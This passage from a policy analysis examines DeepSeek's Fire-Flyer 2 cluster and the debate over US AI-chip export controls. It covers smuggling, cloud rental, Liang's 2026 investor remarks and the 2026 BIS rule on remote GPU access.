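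The network would be a bigger obstacle. DeepSeek reports that even on the H800 cluster, exchanging data between V3's sub-networks took about as long as the calculation, so its engineers hid the delay by doing both at once. That cluster's network adapters could carry about 102 terabytes per second in total, while Fire-Flyer 2, with one adapter per server, could carry about 31. If the traffic stayed the same, the exchange would take more than three times as long, and the run would last about six months instead of 35 days. This too is only a rough estimate, because some of the traffic stays inside a server and DeepSeek could have redesigned the model to send less.

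Fire-Flyer 2 was better suited to the smaller experiments that DeepSeek left out of the cost it gave for V3. If the cluster also ran at 35% of its peak speed, it could perform about ten times as many operations in a year as V3's pre-training required. DeepSeek therefore had enough computing power for a large research programme even without the disputed Hopper chips.

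## What the cluster shows about US export controls

High-Flyer bought most or all of its A100s before the autumn 2022 ban, so the ban did not stop it from building Fire-Flyer 2. Analysts disagree about what this means for policy. Some think the controls make Chinese engineers better, some that they work slowly and need tightening, and others that they are too easily evaded to be worth keeping in their present form.

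### Three positions

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after Nvidia's record fall, argues that scarcity fosters innovation. American companies can buy so much computing power that they feel little pressure to use it efficiently, while DeepSeek's engineers had to find ways to train models with less. The controls may therefore be speeding up China's progress. This would hurt the United States more once China makes its own leading chips, because China would then have both the hardware and the efficient methods. Angela Zhang (2025), a law professor, also argues that the restrictions had the opposite of their intended effect.

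Heim and Huang reply that real controls began only in October 2023, when H800 sales stopped, and that DeepSeek was still using chips from before that date. They expect a shortage when Chinese companies need to replace or expand their data centres. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which Heim co-wrote, and CSIS agree and call for tighter controls. RAND asked the government to restrict the H20 as well and to give the office that enforces the rules more money and technical staff.

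Shortly before V3 came out, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that hardware controls cannot achieve their aim. Chinese companies obtain restricted chips through stockpiles, smugglers, subsidiaries and rental, and better software makes the permitted chips good enough. Chip makers also have a strong financial reason to design products that fall just below any new threshold. Gupta and colleagues recommend that the government track Chinese papers and code, and train its own models on limited hardware to learn what is possible.

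These views can overlap. The World Economic Forum (2025) argues that the controls widened the gap in computing power in the short term and prompted a burst of work on efficiency.

The Fire-Flyer paper plays a small part in this debate. RAND, like Heim and Huang, mentions the cluster of 10,000 A100s but not the paper, and CSIS takes its count of the chips from the Financial Times. Neither Brookings nor Gupta and colleagues mention the cluster or the paper. Most of these analysts discuss how many chips Fire-Flyer 2 has, but not how High-Flyer built it.

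The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* cites the Fire-Flyer paper and infers that the same savings "likely" applied to DeepSeek's H800 clusters. It also counts HFReduce among the software behind R1. DeepSeek's later description of the V3 cluster, which has a network adapter for every GPU, gives little support to either claim. The policy advice draws on two of the positions in the debate, that constraints encouraged innovation and that the government should close gaps in the export rules faster.

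### Did the efficiency work begin with the controls?

High-Flyer chose its cheaper servers in 2021, when it could still legally buy Nvidia's best. An and colleagues give cost as the reason. They write that AI's demand for computing power grows tenfold a year while chips become only three times as fast every two years, and that renting from a cloud provider for about two years can cost as much as buying a whole cluster. They say ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also economised by starting with PCIe cards, then moved to servers like Nvidia's when large language models arrived.

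An and colleagues gave this account of their motives in 2024, after the purchase, but the purchase itself supports it. A fund short of chips rather than money would have had little reason to pick the slower version of the A100.

V3 is stronger evidence that the controls had some influence. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of DeepSeek's methods are ideal for chips with slow links like the H800's. On H100s, DeepSeek's engineers would have had less need to hide communication delays by running calculations at the same time, so the controls probably affected which problems they worked on. It is much less clear whether the controls made DeepSeek more efficient overall, since some of that work only recovered speed lost to the slower links.

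Another of DeepSeek's main savings, multi-head latent attention, seems to have had a different origin. In a second interview with the journalist Yu in July 2024, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said it began with a young researcher who had studied how earlier designs evolved and thought of trying an alternative. The technique cuts memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount, which helps on any chip. But Liang also told Yu that DeepSeek studied new model structures to get more ability out of limited resources, which is close to what Brookings argues.

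RAND and CSIS, like Amodei, point out that the whole field was becoming more efficient. According to RAND, the computing power needed for a given result has halved about every eight months for 12 years. That makes 18 halvings, or a reduction by a factor of about 262,000. CSIS cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI of a threefold improvement each year, which is nearly the same rate. If V3 was on this trend, it showed no extra efficiency that could be attributed to the controls.

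This is a good argument against the claim that controls caused a leap. It can't show what DeepSeek would have done with more chips, because the trend is an average across many laboratories. CSIS also accepts that some of DeepSeek's techniques were new, so Brookings could still be right that the company worked on problems Americans had neglected. Liang seems to agree with Brookings. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, published a translated transcript of his meeting with investors in 2026, in which he says American laboratories never learned to cut costs because they did not have to. Liang has not confirmed the transcript.

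### Did efficiency need a large stock of chips first?

Heim and Huang suggest that DeepSeek learned to save chips by experimenting on a great many of them. If they are right, its efficiency came from having ample computing power rather than from scarcity. RAND adds that if a lack of computing power produced better ideas, start-ups with few chips would lead the field, and they do not.

Gupta and colleagues disagree, pointing to American university laboratories, which also cannot get enough good chips and have also turned to optimisation. Most of the methods they list fit a model onto limited hardware, for example by storing numbers less precisely or splitting the model across several chips. A small group can test many of these methods with little computing power. New model designs such as multi-head latent attention require more. An and colleagues write that AI developers need at least tens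 of thousands of GPUs because researchers often train several models at once.

A large stock of chips was clearly not enough on its own. Four bigger Chinese companies had one too, yet when DeepSeek's low prices set off a price war in May 2024, Liang said the big companies' models cost much more to run than his. DeepSeek may have been fortunate to have enough chips to experiment freely, but not so many that it could waste them. That is a guess, because nobody has compared similar laboratories with and without such a stock.

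If DeepSeek needed its stock of chips to succeed, a Chinese laboratory founded after October 2023 would struggle to repeat that success, which would then be a poor guide to the controls' later effects.

### Liang's remarks on chips

Supporters of the controls rely on two things Liang said in the July 2024 interview. When Yu asked about plans to raise money, Liang answered that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." This is direct evidence against the idea that DeepSeek was better off with fewer chips. However, he was explaining why he did not need investors, and he did not estimate how much the bans had hindered him.

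Analysts have misread Liang's other remark. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because of weaker model structures and training methods, and that getting less out of their data doubled the requirement again, to four times as much. CSIS attributes a twofold to fourfold handicap to the use of H800s instead of H100s. Heim and Huang call the gap a fourfold "compute disadvantage", and their quotation starts just after Liang's words about model structure and training.

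In the full translation, Liang is talking about technique and does not mention chips. His figure is how much more computing power Chinese developers needed to get the same result, not how much they had. The CSIS reading is also hard to reconcile with Heim and Huang's own statement that the H800 performs about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's work. A chip shortage does hurt a laboratory more if its methods are weaker, so the two problems would have made each other worse. But DeepSeek could improve its methods without buying anything, and Liang said it was trying to.

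CSIS offers DeepSeek's outages in early 2025 as further evidence. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks when it stopped accepting new users, while CSIS thinks the company ran out of capacity. That may be right, but CSIS also reports that OpenAI had to limit use of GPT-4.5 because it lacked GPUs. Companies with far more chips run short too, so an outage is weak evidence about export controls.

The difference in scale is better evidence that computing power still matters. In early 2025 the largest AI cluster, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 H100s, almost 100 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. American companies can apply DeepSeek's published methods on clusters of that size. Heim and Huang add that AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their computing power to run models for users, so they still need chips even when training takes little computing power.

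### Evasion and its effects

There is plenty of evidence that Chinese companies get around the controls, but much less that the controls have no effect.

Industry sources told CSIS that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. Journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of sales to China worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. If the networks' sales do not overlap, they total at least $800 million, or about 32,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. That is more than 15 times as many chips as in V3's training cluster, but only about a sixth as many as in xAI's. Smuggling on this scale could supply several laboratories without closing the gap with the United States.

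Chinese companies turned to large-scale smuggling after they lost access to A800s and H800s. This timing suggests that the controls mattered, since it means the legal alternatives no longer met the companies' needs.

Gupta and colleagues' main example is Tencent, a Chinese technology company that said it trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, which were legal at the time. This is good evidence that a skilled team can train a strong model on a permitted chip. But Gupta and colleagues understate the difficulty, because they credit the H20 with three-quarters of the H100's performance, when its peak speed is only about 15% of the H100's. Based on peak speed alone, V3's 57-day run on 2,048 H800s would have taken about 13,700 H20s, or more than a year on 2,048 H20s. Limiting chip speed this much makes training slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

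They also tried to identify Tencent's chips from its published code. The code uses a communication library that works only on Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation, and a networking feature that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. This method cannot distinguish a restricted A100 or H100 from a legal H20, so the evidence for restricted chips comes from what the developers disclosed. Tencent used A100s for an image model, but it could have bought them before the ban. A research team linked to Tencent used eight H100s for a model that generates video games, which proves that the team had access to some restricted chips but not to large numbers of them.

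The export controls did not cover cloud rental, so Chinese companies could use restricted chips without smuggling them. The Financial Times found that iFlytek and SenseTime, two Chinese companies under US sanctions, were using A100s through a cloud provider. Heim and Huang wrote in January 2025 that, under the controls, DeepSeek could rent from Chinese and foreign clouds without limit.

These cases weaken the argument for tightening controls more than the claim that controls have an effect. Tighter rules help only if the government closes gaps before buyers have used them, and its record is poor. It took about ten months to stop H800 sales after officials saw the problem. Reports of a plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run large models quickly, emerged in July 2024, but the government did not issue the rule until December, and RAND thinks Chinese companies built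 up a large stock in the meantime. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted chips for Huawei before a January 2025 rule addressed the problem. RAND concludes that enforcement must become faster, while Gupta and colleagues expect each new threshold to fail as the last one did.

### What had changed by 2026

Heim and Huang's prediction that the controls would bite later can now be compared with events. The Yicai reporter Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, described minutes of Liang's 2026 meeting with investors. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed them. According to the minutes:

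- DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of it delivered in the previous two months.
- It believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about one-twentieth of their computing power.
- The largest models had about 800 billion active parameters (those used for each token), compared with tens of billions in China's most advanced models.

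Liang attributed all the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. In early 2025, CSIS had judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, which suggests a gap of about six months. If both judgements are right, the gap has roughly doubled, as the prediction implied. But the two gaps were not measured in the same way, and Liang was speaking to investors, who would rather hear that the problem was a shortage of resources than a shortage of ideas.

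The minutes also conflict with the most quoted estimate of DeepSeek's chips, SemiAnalysis's for early 2025, which implies raw speed equal to about 24,500 H100s. If most of the 20,000 had just arrived, the company previously had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000. Either the estimate was too high, or the minutes omit some chips or use a different measure.

Export controls can explain only part of the gap. Liang said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters even if it spent everything it had just raised, more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), on computing power. By 2026, then, money had become a constraint too. In The Low Down's transcript, he also says DeepSeek needs more high-quality labelled data, and that neither money nor chips limit how fast it can produce this data. That does not fit his statement that every difference comes down to computing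 power.

Huawei had advanced more than RAND expected. In February 2025 RAND called Huawei's AI chips uncompetitive and said they were falling further behind. The 2026 minutes describe Huawei's 950 SuperPod, a large system of linked chips, as comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. A system can reach that level by linking more chips, so each Huawei chip may still be weaker than Nvidia's. According to the minutes, the main constraint is production capacity. This fits CSIS's expectation that a lack of advanced chip-making machines would hold Huawei back, and it makes controls on those machines more important than limits on Nvidia's sales.

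US policy also loosened in some respects, which makes the prediction harder to test. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more memory. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to US customers, and production for China may not take manufacturing capacity from chips meant for the United States. These conditions address one of CSIS's arguments for the controls, that while Nvidia cannot meet demand, each chip sold to China is one that another customer, usually American, does without. It is unclear from the minutes whether DeepSeek's recent deliveries were licensed Nvidia chips, Huawei chips or something else.

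Other rules became tighter. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, report that on 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even at their sites abroad. In November BIS (2026) announced a rule on renting chips in other countries. It published the rule on 19 November, with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

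Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there pass chips on, but it exempts many American-owned customers. Singapore had already drawn attention because, CSIS reports, it was the billing address for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in one year but the shipping address for only 2%.

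The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. DeepSeek's known machines would compare with the threshold as follows:

| Chips | Approximate score | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-Flyer 2: 10,000 A100s | 50 million | 416% |
| V3 training: 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 270% |
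| R1 training: 512 H800s | 8 million | 68% |

A foreign data centre with no other Chinese customers could therefore still rent a Chinese company enough chips for a training run like R1's, but not for one like V3's. The threshold applies to the combined total of data centres that are linked to work as one, which makes it harder to split a large training run between sites. Data centres that already provided more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chip purchases.
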